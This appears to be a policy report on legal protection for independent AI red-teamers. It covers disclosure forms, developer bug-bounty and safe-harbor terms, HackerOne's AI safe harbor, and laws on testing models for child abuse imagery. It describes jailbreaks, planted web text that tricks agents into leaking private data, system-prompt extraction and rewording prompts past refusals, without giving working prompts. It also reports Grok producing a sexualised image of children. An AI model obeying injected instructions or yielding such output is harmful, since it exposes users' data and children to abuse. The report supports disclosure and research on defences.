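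The last part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive each report and pass it to every affected developer or other company. At present, a researcher who finds a phrase that disables the safeguards of five chatbots has to find five reporting channels and fill in five different forms. With the center, she would send one report. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute says the 34 authors also want governments, when they buy AI systems, to favor those that third parties evaluate.

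*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since turned some of these ideas into software. The team compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a shared form with six required fields. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the third question sees directions to the proper authorities instead of an upload button, because possessing or sending such material can itself be a crime.

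The form can send one report to several developers, public agencies and databases. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it in July, the form was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. A month later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) said that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

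A better reporting form doesn't replace a safe harbor, even if it allows anonymous reports. Anonymity is weak protection for someone who has tested a hosted model, because a useful report includes the prompts, and the company can search its logs for the account that sent them.

### Would abusers pose as researchers?

Facebook's objection in 2018 applies at least as strongly to AI, where a malicious user and a red-teamer may type identical prompts.

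The conduct test works well for lawsuits. Someone who obtains extremist leaflets and distributes them has broken the conditions, so the company can sue him as easily as it could without the safe harbor, even if he calls himself a researcher. Longpre and colleagues conclude that this kind of safe harbor would not make misuse any easier.

The answer is weaker for accounts, because a malicious user may already have the instructions he wanted by the time anyone judges his conduct. Registration reduces this risk, since an abuser would have to give his name, describe his plans and find a recognised institution to vouch for him. Most abusers would presumably not bother, and the company could still suspend anyone who had not registered.

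A few might manage it, however, and for the most dangerous material even one failure could be unacceptable. A company could reasonably offer broad protection to people who test for bias or hate speech, but require specific approval before anyone tries to extract instructions for making a biological weapon. The proposals allow this, because they require researchers to list the sensitive topics they plan to test.

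### Would review cost too much or favour insiders?

Companies ban too many accounts to review each one carefully. A technical safe harbor would require much less work because only registered researchers would get the extra review. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) estimates that thousands of specialists worldwide could help test AI systems. Longpre and colleagues also expect universities and nonprofits to do some of the reviewing in exchange for wider access.

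No one appears to have published an estimate of what a safe harbor would cost. Universities would need staff who understand both AI and its misuse, and they might want insurance if they were held responsible for their researchers' conduct. Companies have also been reluctant for reasons other than money. Klyman and colleagues report that many corporate legal teams are averse to risk, and that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government required it.

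Any approval system also gives someone the power to refuse, and researchers already suspected favouritism in 2024. Longpre and colleagues describe a "strong impression" that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes, while others got no reply. They were reporting an impression among colleagues and did not compare acceptance rates. They propose that developers publish their criteria, guarantee an answer within a set time, give reasons for refusals and have outsiders review the decisions.

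These measures would make favouritism by a company easier to detect, but would do less to reduce the advantage of belonging to a well-known university. A fairer system might let independent testers qualify through their record of responsible reports, as well as through an employer.

Klyman and colleagues say that laboratories with direct connections to the companies do much of the research on jailbreaks, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They give no figures for either group. If they are right, the large number of published jailbreak studies would mostly reflect what well-connected researchers can do, and would be weak evidence that the problem is exaggerated.

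### Would published flaws help attackers?

A tester who publishes a working jailbreak gives it to everyone, including people who could not have found it themselves. Klyman and colleagues respond that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway and secrecy only hides them from the public.

That goes too far, because although a capable government may well find the flaw on its own, a teenager or a lone extremist might depend on someone else's instructions. Longpre and colleagues are more careful in an appendix to their paper. They believe the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risks of misuse, but accept that others may disagree and that the question needs more evidence.

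A better defence of the proposals is that a safe harbor with a waiting period could keep more flaws confidential until developers fix them. A tester who has to report a flaw and wait 90 days before publishing it gives the developer time to respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Without a safe harbor, a tester may be too afraid to report the flaw, or may post it anonymously on social media, where attackers see it as soon as the company does.

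The waiting period works less well when a flaw affects many models. One developer may fix it in a week while another needs months, and the first developer's announcement could alert attackers to the flaw before the second has fixed it. Downloadable models are more difficult to protect because their developers cannot repair copies people already have. The proposed coordination centre could help the affected companies agree on a publication date, and a tester could describe the flaw in general terms without publishing the prompts that exploit it.

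A centre that collected reports of unfixed flaws would be a target for theft, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in the FLARE-AI paper. Their software avoids this risk by keeping no central store of reports and letting the person who writes a report choose who gets it. Every developer, agency and database operator that receives a report still has to keep its copy secure.

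## What developers and bug-bounty platforms now promise

Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after reading an early draft of their 2024 proposal, widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". More than two years later, large developers' legal promises still mostly cover only security flaws. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI appears to promise not to close a good-faith tester's account.

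### What remains of OpenAI's change

In early 2024, legal promises from developers other than OpenAI covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI's new wording went further, though Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities it protected. A university team testing a model for bias would presumably have qualified for protection, but an independent artist like Reid Southen might not have counted as academic. The other exception Longpre and colleagues named was Cohere, a Canadian developer that allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise.

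OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025) contains neither of OpenAI's phrases and no promise not to sue. In it, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith and refers them to its bug bounty programme for the detailed rules. On a help page, OpenAI tells testers that the policy explains how to "request authorization for testing", but the policy includes no such procedure.

On 20 November 2025, OpenAI updated the policy and issued rules for assigning CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws. The rules (OpenAI, 2025) exclude problems with a model's behaviour or content, such as jailbreaks, and ask people to report those through other channels. OpenAI's new usage policy, which bans "unsolicited safety testing", took effect on 20 November 2026.

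OpenAI's bounty rules may still include some version of its 2024 promise, but its disclosure policy contains no promise that an academic can rely on. She could ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it permits her study, though Longpre's team got no reply to a similar question in 2024.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A tester might show, for example, that text planted on a web page can trick someone's agent into leaking private data. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time.

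The bounty also rewards finding outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. Both kinds of discovery have got people into trouble elsewhere, and o1 users received warning emails in 2024 for something similar to the first. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could take discrete steps to fix them. The announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts.

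### What the other developers promise

Anthropic's legal promise covers only security research. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, the company promises not to take legal action over research by anyone who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It generally presumes good faith if the tester complies. Testers must test solely to find and report vulnerabilities, avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic, and wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw.

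The policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Both policies invite people to email Anthropic about such problems, but neither extends the legal promise to research that finds them.

Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 to Anthropic's "final and sole discretion" over good faith, and the 2026 policy still contains those words. A clause more helpful to researchers keeps flaws they have already reported under the old version if Anthropic changes the policy, so the company can't tighten the rules for them afterwards. The clause doesn't cover researchers who are still in the middle of a study when the policy changes.

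Google's abuse programme accepts reports of training-data extraction and model theft, among other things, but not jailbreaks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compares seven developers. It is less clear whether Google also makes a legal promise. Longpre and colleagues recorded no safe harbor for Google in their 2024 table, but their text lists it among companies that have one.

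The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's bounties cover only privacy and security problems, such as models that can be made to reveal their training data. Meta's 2024 safe harbor for security research, like Anthropic's, let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

GitHub, a code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also grants a limited exemption from its other site rules. These protections are fairly generous to people looking for security flaws in GitHub, but they may not extend to Microsoft's own chatbots.

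xAI, which sued a Grok user in 2026 over prompts meant to defeat its safeguards, offers testers very little. It shares a bounty programme with X, and X's rules exclude "model issues" and reports about getting round Grok's rate limits. xAI asks people to email its safety team about jailbreaks. Its security guidelines state that bounty hunters take part at their own risk, and they cap at $200 what a participant can recover from the company if something goes wrong. Neither company promises not to sue.

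| Developer | Covers harmful or biased output | Rules out lawsuits | Rules out suspension | Judge of good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some harms, mainly from agents; not jailbreaks | Not in its disclosure policy | Not in its disclosure policy | Not stated there |
| Anthropic | No | For security research | No | Anthropic |
| Google | Some attacks on models; not jailbreaks (2025) | Unclear (2024) | No known promise | Unclear |
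| Meta | No (2025) | For security research (2024) | No known promise | Meta (2024) |
| Microsoft | No known promise | For security research on GitHub | No known promise | Unclear |
| xAI | No | No | No | Not stated |

The dated entries for Google and Meta may no longer be current, since companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like.

IBM (2025) makes a much firmer promise than any of these, but its scope is no wider. IBM treats good-faith security research as authorised, waives any of its terms that conflict with the research, and promises not to pursue or recommend legal action. If someone else sues the researcher, IBM will make its authorisation known. These commitments include most of the legal wording Longpre and colleagues asked for. But IBM's definition covers only security testing, so a study of whether one of its models discriminates against job applicants would probably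 not be protected.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne tried to close this gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It had offered similar wording for security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, since 2022. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said a second text was needed because the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026).

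HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and must use what she learns mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or the people who use it.

The words "unintended outcome" in HackerOne's AI definition bring in bias and harmful output, which its security definition leaves out. The security definition covers access "solely" for good-faith testing. The AI definition omits "solely", so a researcher who also wants to publish a paper has less to worry about.

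The condition about users fits bias research less well. If a hiring manager asks a chatbot to screen applicants, the manager is the user, but a study of the chatbot's bias is meant to protect the applicants. A company would look unreasonable if it relied on that distinction, and a researcher could answer that an employer is also safer with a tool that doesn't discriminate. Adding "or those affected by it" would remove the doubt.

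An organisation that adopts the statement makes three commitments:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service and usage rules that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technological measures that protect the system.
- If someone else takes legal action against her, it will make known that she acted in good faith, provided that she asks and it has the information.

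The exemption from the terms removes most of the basis for a contract claim. The statement doesn't mention the CFAA, but it describes the research as "authorized activity", which would make a CFAA claim very hard to win. The promise about technological measures covers claims under Section 1201, including the disputed case of a researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt.

#### Conditions and exclusions

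The protection applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". This is awkward for a researcher who tests a hiring model and finds no bias, because she may think she has nothing to report. She should probably report the result anyway. It's also unclear whether she is protected if the company closes its programme halfway through her study. The wording would be better if it protected research from the start, as HackerOne itself advises.

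HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith include withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to create a competing product. The last example matters because, according to Henderson and Lemley, AI companies have accused researchers of using model outputs to train rival models. HackerOne's wording refers to a competing product or service, so an academic who trained a small model only to study where a bias comes from would have a good argument that she was still protected.

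Unlike Anthropic's policy, the statement doesn't make the company the judge of good faith. In its guide to the framework, HackerOne tells the two sides to look to common research practice if they disagree. It also lists the 2024 and 2025 proposals by Longpre, Klyman and their colleagues among the recommendations the framework follows.

The statement does not include the proposed technical safe harbor, however, and never mentions accounts. A researcher could argue that a company has no grounds to ban her under a usage policy from which it has exempted her. But an automated filter would still flag her prompts, and terms like Midjourney's let a company close an account for any reason.

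#### Who has adopted it

HackerOne cannot waive another company's rights, so the statement binds only organisations that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. If a recruitment firm builds a hiring assistant on an OpenAI model and adopts the statement, it promises not to sue a researcher who tests the assistant. But the firm cannot exempt her from OpenAI's usage policy, and OpenAI could still block her prompts or complain to the firm about them.

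HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new programmes, but organisations must opt in to the AI version. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, which makes it harder for an organisation to withdraw quietly. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so a company could display the badge without opening its main chatbot to testers.

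HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. Each adopter's programme page carries a badge, so a researcher can check whether a particular company has adopted the safe harbor, but the badges don't show how many companies have done so.

None of the six large developers appears to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers when it launched the framework, but its record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 2026 doesn't mark the programme as protected by either the AI safe harbor or the security version. The older disclosure programme that Anthropic closed the same day was marked as protected by the security version (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Johnson asked them for comment in January.

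A large chatbot developer takes a greater risk by adopting the statement than a bank that wants outsiders to test its customer-service bot. The developer would be relaxing its usage policy on a system that can produce far more dangerous material and that malicious users also want to exploit. This risk may justify excluding a few subjects, such as biological weapons, but it is a poor reason to refuse protection for tests of hiring bias.

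### Bounties for model flaws

For years, companies that paid for security flaws would not pay for flaws in their models' outputs. OpenAI explained in its 2023 bounty rules that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget reported. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

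In 2024, Anthropic was starting to test a bug bounty program with HackerOne. It invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards consistently and on many topics. The following year, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak that defeated a new, unreleased set of filters. The company was mainly interested in jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

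Rewards have since grown. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into a permanent private programme. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* describes a pool of up to $100,000 for invited researchers who attack the company's Granite models. IBM plans to use successful attacks to create training data that makes the models more resistant.

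Some bounties cover a wider range of problems. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that want to run one, includes both security and safety problems, and counts the leak of a system prompt as a security flaw. 0DIN, another bounty platform, offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, according to its *Program Scope*. But a platform that buys a jailbreak cannot waive the rights of the company whose model was jailbroken, so that company could still ban the finder.

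Bounties work best for flaws that are easy to reproduce and fix. A company can reproduce a jailbreak in a minute, block it and pay the finder. The résumé researcher may need thousands of applications to show a small gap, and the company might have to retrain the model to remove it. OpenAI's requirement of "actionable, discrete remediation steps" will tend to exclude findings like hers.

OpenAI's 2023 explanation is a reasonable argument against paying for every biased answer, since someone has to check each claim and decide what it is worth. It is a much weaker argument against promising not to sue, because a company can keep that promise without checking, fixing or paying for anything.

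### Permission by invitation

Several companies also permit selected outsiders to test or study their models. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of outside red-teamers. According to Johnson, OpenAI commissions the work and chooses who does it, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate access programme to study subjects such as safety and misuse.

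The biological-risk bounty works similarly. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements normally restrict what signers may publish.

Testers invited to these programmes have clear permission, may earn money, and can sometimes try a system before its release. Vetting them is sensible when the tests concern biological weapons, because a malicious person could do great harm with one successful jailbreak.

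A safe harbor protects anyone who meets its conditions, including people the company doesn't know or would rather not hear from, whereas the company decides who gets an invitation. It is very unlikely that Midjourney would have invited a film artist to test whether its product copied films. The company can also end an invitation programme whenever it likes, and it chooses the subject of the tests. OpenAI has a bounty for biological risks but lists none for racial bias.

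"Access" in a programme for cybersecurity researchers can mean two things. A company may let a researcher attack its model, or it may let her use the model to find vulnerabilities in other software. The second kind can include help that ordinary users can't get from the model, but it doesn't authorise her to test the model itself, for bias or anything else, unless the agreement includes that.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. An evaluation that requires a company's permission can still be rigorous, but the public cannot know about the evaluations the company turned down.

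### One hiring test under three policies

Suppose the résumé researcher runs her test through a company's API. She sends 48,048 résumés. The model refuses to judge some applicants, so she rewords the question until it answers. She finds that the model favours white-sounding names by two percentage points, reports the gap to the company, and wants to publish it.

**OpenAI.** It is unclear whether the usage policy permits her test, particularly the reworded questions, and the disclosure policy doesn't waive any rule she may have broken. She could submit the result to the Safety Bug Bounty, but OpenAI might well reject it because a small statistical gap has no discrete fix. She may never face consequences, but if OpenAI closes her account or threatens to sue, she has no clear promise to cite.

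**Anthropic.** Most of her questions are ordinary and probably don't break the ban on jailbreaking, but the reworded ones might, since she had no prior authorisation. Anthropic would accept her findings by email, but its promise not to sue doesn't help her because the policy excludes problems with a model's responses. The policy doesn't protect her account either. Even if Anthropic chose to treat the bias as a vulnerability, it alone would decide whether she had acted in good faith, and it could hold the amount of traffic she generated against her.

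**If the company has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor,** she would be in a far stronger legal position than under the other two policies. A racial gap is a "potential flaw" and probably an "unintended outcome", so her test fits the definition, as long as the company owns or controls the model and her work avoids harm. The company has exempted her from its rules against scripts and rewording where they would interfere with the research. It has also promised not to sue her, even for getting past the model's refusals. The statement sets no waiting period before publication, though the company's bounty programme may have one. If an automated filter closed her account after 10,000 résumés, she could ask the company to honour the exemption, but it has not promised to restore her account.

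## Protections that only governments can give

A company's safe harbor cannot make a crime legal or bind anyone but the company. This matters most when the output a tester is looking for is itself illegal.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so she writes prompts designed to get past its filters. If the filters fail, she has found the flaw, but she may also have committed a crime by making the image, whatever her reason.

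Such a failure occurred in late December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok generated and shared an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing at a user's request, according to an apology posted on Grok's X account and quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. Another user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology, so it is poor evidence of what xAI had concluded. But the wider scandal over Grok's sexualised images led to restrictions on the chatbot and bans in some countries.

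### What American law forbids

Most AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the United States. According to Riana Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), the First Amendment protects some of these images but not others, such as faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has since become a leading advocate of a safe harbor for people who test models for this material.

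A recent case shows how little the constitutional protection would help a tester. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images at the Wisconsin home of Steven Anderegg, many of them showing children in sexually explicit conduct. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, he was charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge as unconstitutional. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. It ruled that the First Amendment protects possession of such images at home if they depict no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*.

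The ruling concerned only possession, but a tester also produces images. She probably does so in an office or laboratory, on a company's servers, and she may have to show somebody the images to prove the flaw. She also can't be sure beforehand that the model won't generate a real child's face. Even the protection for private possession may not last. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) reports that Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, invited the Supreme Court to revisit the 1969 and 2002 precedents behind it.

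Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can make such material. Arkansas and some other states have exempted adversarial testing from their possession laws. A tester in Arkansas could still face charges under federal law, which is stricter.

There is some evidence that the law deters this work. Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025 and found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The interviewees included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims, so only some of them could have known how AI companies test their models. But the British government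 has described the same problem and changed the law because of it.

### Testing without making the images

Testers have found ways to avoid making illegal images, but each has a drawback. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, recommends testing separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a naked adult, which doesn't require asking for anything illegal. If the model can do both, Thorn suggests assuming that it can combine them.

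The same reasoning suggests removing one of the concepts from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is part of a team testing how well this works. The team used an automatic filter to remove about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. In preliminary results, the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The team used glasses as a harmless stand-in so that it could study the problem without breaking the law.

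A test like this gives some evidence about what a model can do, but much less about whether the finished product would block a real request. A hosted image generator also filters prompts and outputs, and the direct way to test those filters is to try what an abuser would try. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" against people who accept no such limits.

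Another option is to work with an organisation that may lawfully handle the images. In the United States, the only group with federal authorisation is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives companies' reports of abuse material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said his team has to wait for feedback from authorised partners when its own models underperform, which slows the work. He said Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but the law leaves too much uncertainty about which parts are risky.

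Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to a set of principles from Thorn that includes red teaming for this material. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts do this testing. Few companies discuss their methods in public, possibly because they fear the legal consequences, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the tests are. A third-party evaluator is in a worse position because she has no company lawyers and may have no authorised partner.

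### Pfefferkorn's options for the United States

Pfefferkorn thinks the most effective remedy would be a narrow federal statute that lets AI companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She renewed the call in a New York Times article in January 2026, after the Grok scandal, and urged Congress to hold hearings immediately, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that companies are afraid to test because the law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users.

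Pfefferkorn has also suggested quicker measures. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" saying that it will not prosecute this kind of testing, much as its 2022 policy did for security research, or the president could issue an executive order. Either could be withdrawn suddenly. For example, President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could also negotiate a private agreement with the Justice Department, but Pfefferkorn points out that this would not work on a large scale. It would be even less practical for a lone academic.

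The risk that abusers would pose as testers is more serious here than for most red teaming, because the output is what they want. Pfefferkorn suggests giving immunity only to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make it much easier to exclude impostors, and the company could be held accountable for its staff. It would also exclude every third-party evaluator, so the public would have to rely on companies' own accounts of how safe their image generators are.

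Politics is another obstacle. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see safer red teaming as a favour to Big Tech, which they would rather punish. She recommends a short, single-purpose bill like the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to keep their reports of abuse material for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

Congress has considered immunity for others who handle these images. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill to protect cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement agencies. A company would need a contract with an agency and would have to meet security requirements. The bill had passed one chamber by May 2026. The bill would not protect testers, but a similar design might suit them because it protects named organisations that handle the material under strict conditions.

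### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has gone further than the United States in offering protection, but that protection is not yet usable. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal there. According to Gullon-Scott, Britain has no real counterpart to the constitutional protection in the Anderegg case, so keeping the images at home would be no defence.

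On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The Home Office wrote in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or ran a significant legal risk if they did. As a result, they could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. An earlier version of the bill allowed authorised testing of tools built to generate CSAM. The amendment extended this to other AI systems and to the other two kinds of image.

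The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not itself protect anyone. It gives a government minister, the Secretary of State, the power to create the protection, which would work as follows:

1. The minister drafts regulations, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve them.
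3. The minister authorises particular people or organisations to test, and may set conditions and charge fees.
4. If an authorised tester makes an illegal image in the course of that work, she has a defence to the offences that the regulations cover.

The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions of an authorisation. Parliament would vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation, which the Home Office regards as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter.

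The minister has had this power since 29 June 2026 but does not appear to have made any regulations yet, so a British tester who makes an illegal image probably has no more legal protection than she had before the Act.

#### Who and what the defence could cover

The Act doesn't say who should receive authorisation. When announcing the plan, the government mentioned the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as a possible tester, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025). The minister could also authorise officials or AI companies. In a House of Lords debate, the government argued, in part, that a technology company could use the defence to find weaknesses in its own models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

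A charity that the government authorises would still be a third-party evaluator, because the developer would not have chosen it. In this respect the British design is better than immunity limited to a company's staff and contractors. But an academic or journalist without authorisation would get no protection, even if she took the same precautions as the charity.

The defence can cover a broad range of offences involving sexual and obscene images. They include distributing indecent images of children as well as making them, so a tester could be protected when she passes evidence to a developer. They also include a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate abuse images, which the government had not brought into force by August 2026. Once it is in force, someone who retrains a model without authorisation to find out how easily an abuser could adapt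 it might commit the offence. The Act provides a defence for acting to prevent crime, but she would have to prove in court that she had done so.

The list contains no terrorism offences. If the researcher with the extremist leaflets broke a British terrorism law, authorisation under section 111 would not help her unless ministers extended the list, which they can do with Parliament's approval.

Section 111 also does not give anyone a right to use a model. As enacted, it places no new obligations on developers and gives testers no power to inspect models, although MLex's summary of the announcement referred to both. An authorised charity that tested a hosted image generator through an ordinary account would have a defence in court, but the developer could still close the account after the first suspicious prompt. To secure access for testers, the government would need the developer's cooperation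 or another law.

Better testing of mainstream products would also solve only part of the problem. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Offenders often make such material with downloadable models they have altered for the purpose, and developers cannot fix those copies. Testing could still help developers make the next model harder to misuse before its release.

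### Proposals to Congress

Most outside tests produce nothing illegal, and for these a government's main task is to limit what companies can do to testers. The Copyright Office suggested in 2024 that Congress might be better placed to help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that both the office and the Justice Department had acknowledged the gap in protection.

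In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress for two laws. One would expand the bug bounty programme that Congress had told the Defense Department to set up for the AI models it was adopting. The programme covered only security flaws, and their draft clause would add "unsafe model behaviors". The department would also have to ensure, where appropriate, that its contracts allowed suppliers' products to be included.

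The contract clause is useful because a developer that wants the government's business has a reason to accept it. But it would cover the models the Defense Department uses, which might differ from the chatbots sold to the public. A bounty also invites people to report flaws but may not protect them if they test something outside its scope.

Klyman and colleagues also wanted Congress to extend a safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to open social-media companies to researchers, to cover generative AI. The safe harbor, in Section 9, protected research on social-media platforms, which probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API. The change would cover researchers whom no company had approved, while a bounty contract might not.

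However, Congress would have to add AI companies to the list of platforms and also extend the safe harbor to cover sending a model new questions and trying to defeat its safeguards. The safe harbor was written for people who collect what a platform already shows its users. Neither of the 2024 proposals appears to have become law.

By February 2025, some of the same researchers wanted policymakers to require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily. Stanford HAI's recommendation covered only outputs that break a company's rules without otherwise breaking the law, so a tester who looks for illegal images would need protection from a separate law.

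Congress has since turned to bills on the developers of the most capable models, including the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills of 2026. Closer supervision of developers would not by itself protect outside testers. A government evaluator can get access through a regulator's powers, but a professor with an ordinary account depends on the company's usage policy unless the law expressly limits how the company may enforce it.

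### State laws on frontier AI

States have passed more law on advanced AI than Congress has, but little of it concerns outside researchers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026). Four of them had become law: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a Connecticut act. These laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents, and some also require audits.

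Disclose.io found that none of the ten bills it reviewed contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced AI model, such as asking a chatbot to help find security flaws in a bank's website with the bank's permission. The review did not set out to cover research on AI models themselves, such as tests of the chatbot. But the duties it describes fall on developers, and none requires them to tolerate outside testing.

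Other parts of these laws don't replace a safe harbor. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but a third-party evaluator isn't an employee. An auditor hired by the developer already has permission, so rules about audits don't help researchers who lack it.

The laws might even make developers less tolerant. Several of the bills list cyberattacks among the disasters that developers must plan for. Disclose.io argues that this gives companies another reason to refuse ambiguous requests about hacking, and that most of the bills give them no reason to check first whether the user has permission. California and the states with similar wording count only events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test causes. But companies try to prevent such events by restricting the abilities that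 could lead to them, and those restrictions also affect ordinary users.

Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that AI companies were already refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. If the inference is right, research on AI could suffer in a similar way. A developer with a written duty to prevent cyberattacks would have one more reason to close the account of a red-teamer who keeps asking for malicious code. But the same duty could also lead a sensible developer to welcome the red-teamer's findings, so it might either help or hinder research.

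The bills differ in which tests they protect. A Michigan bill excludes "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deploying one, which helps a laboratory testing its own model but not an outside tester. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access that is "without authorization" or exceeds the permission given, and that damages data or a system, so a test approved by the system's owner does not count. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but notes that it still lets an AI company treat the test as misuse.

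### European rules

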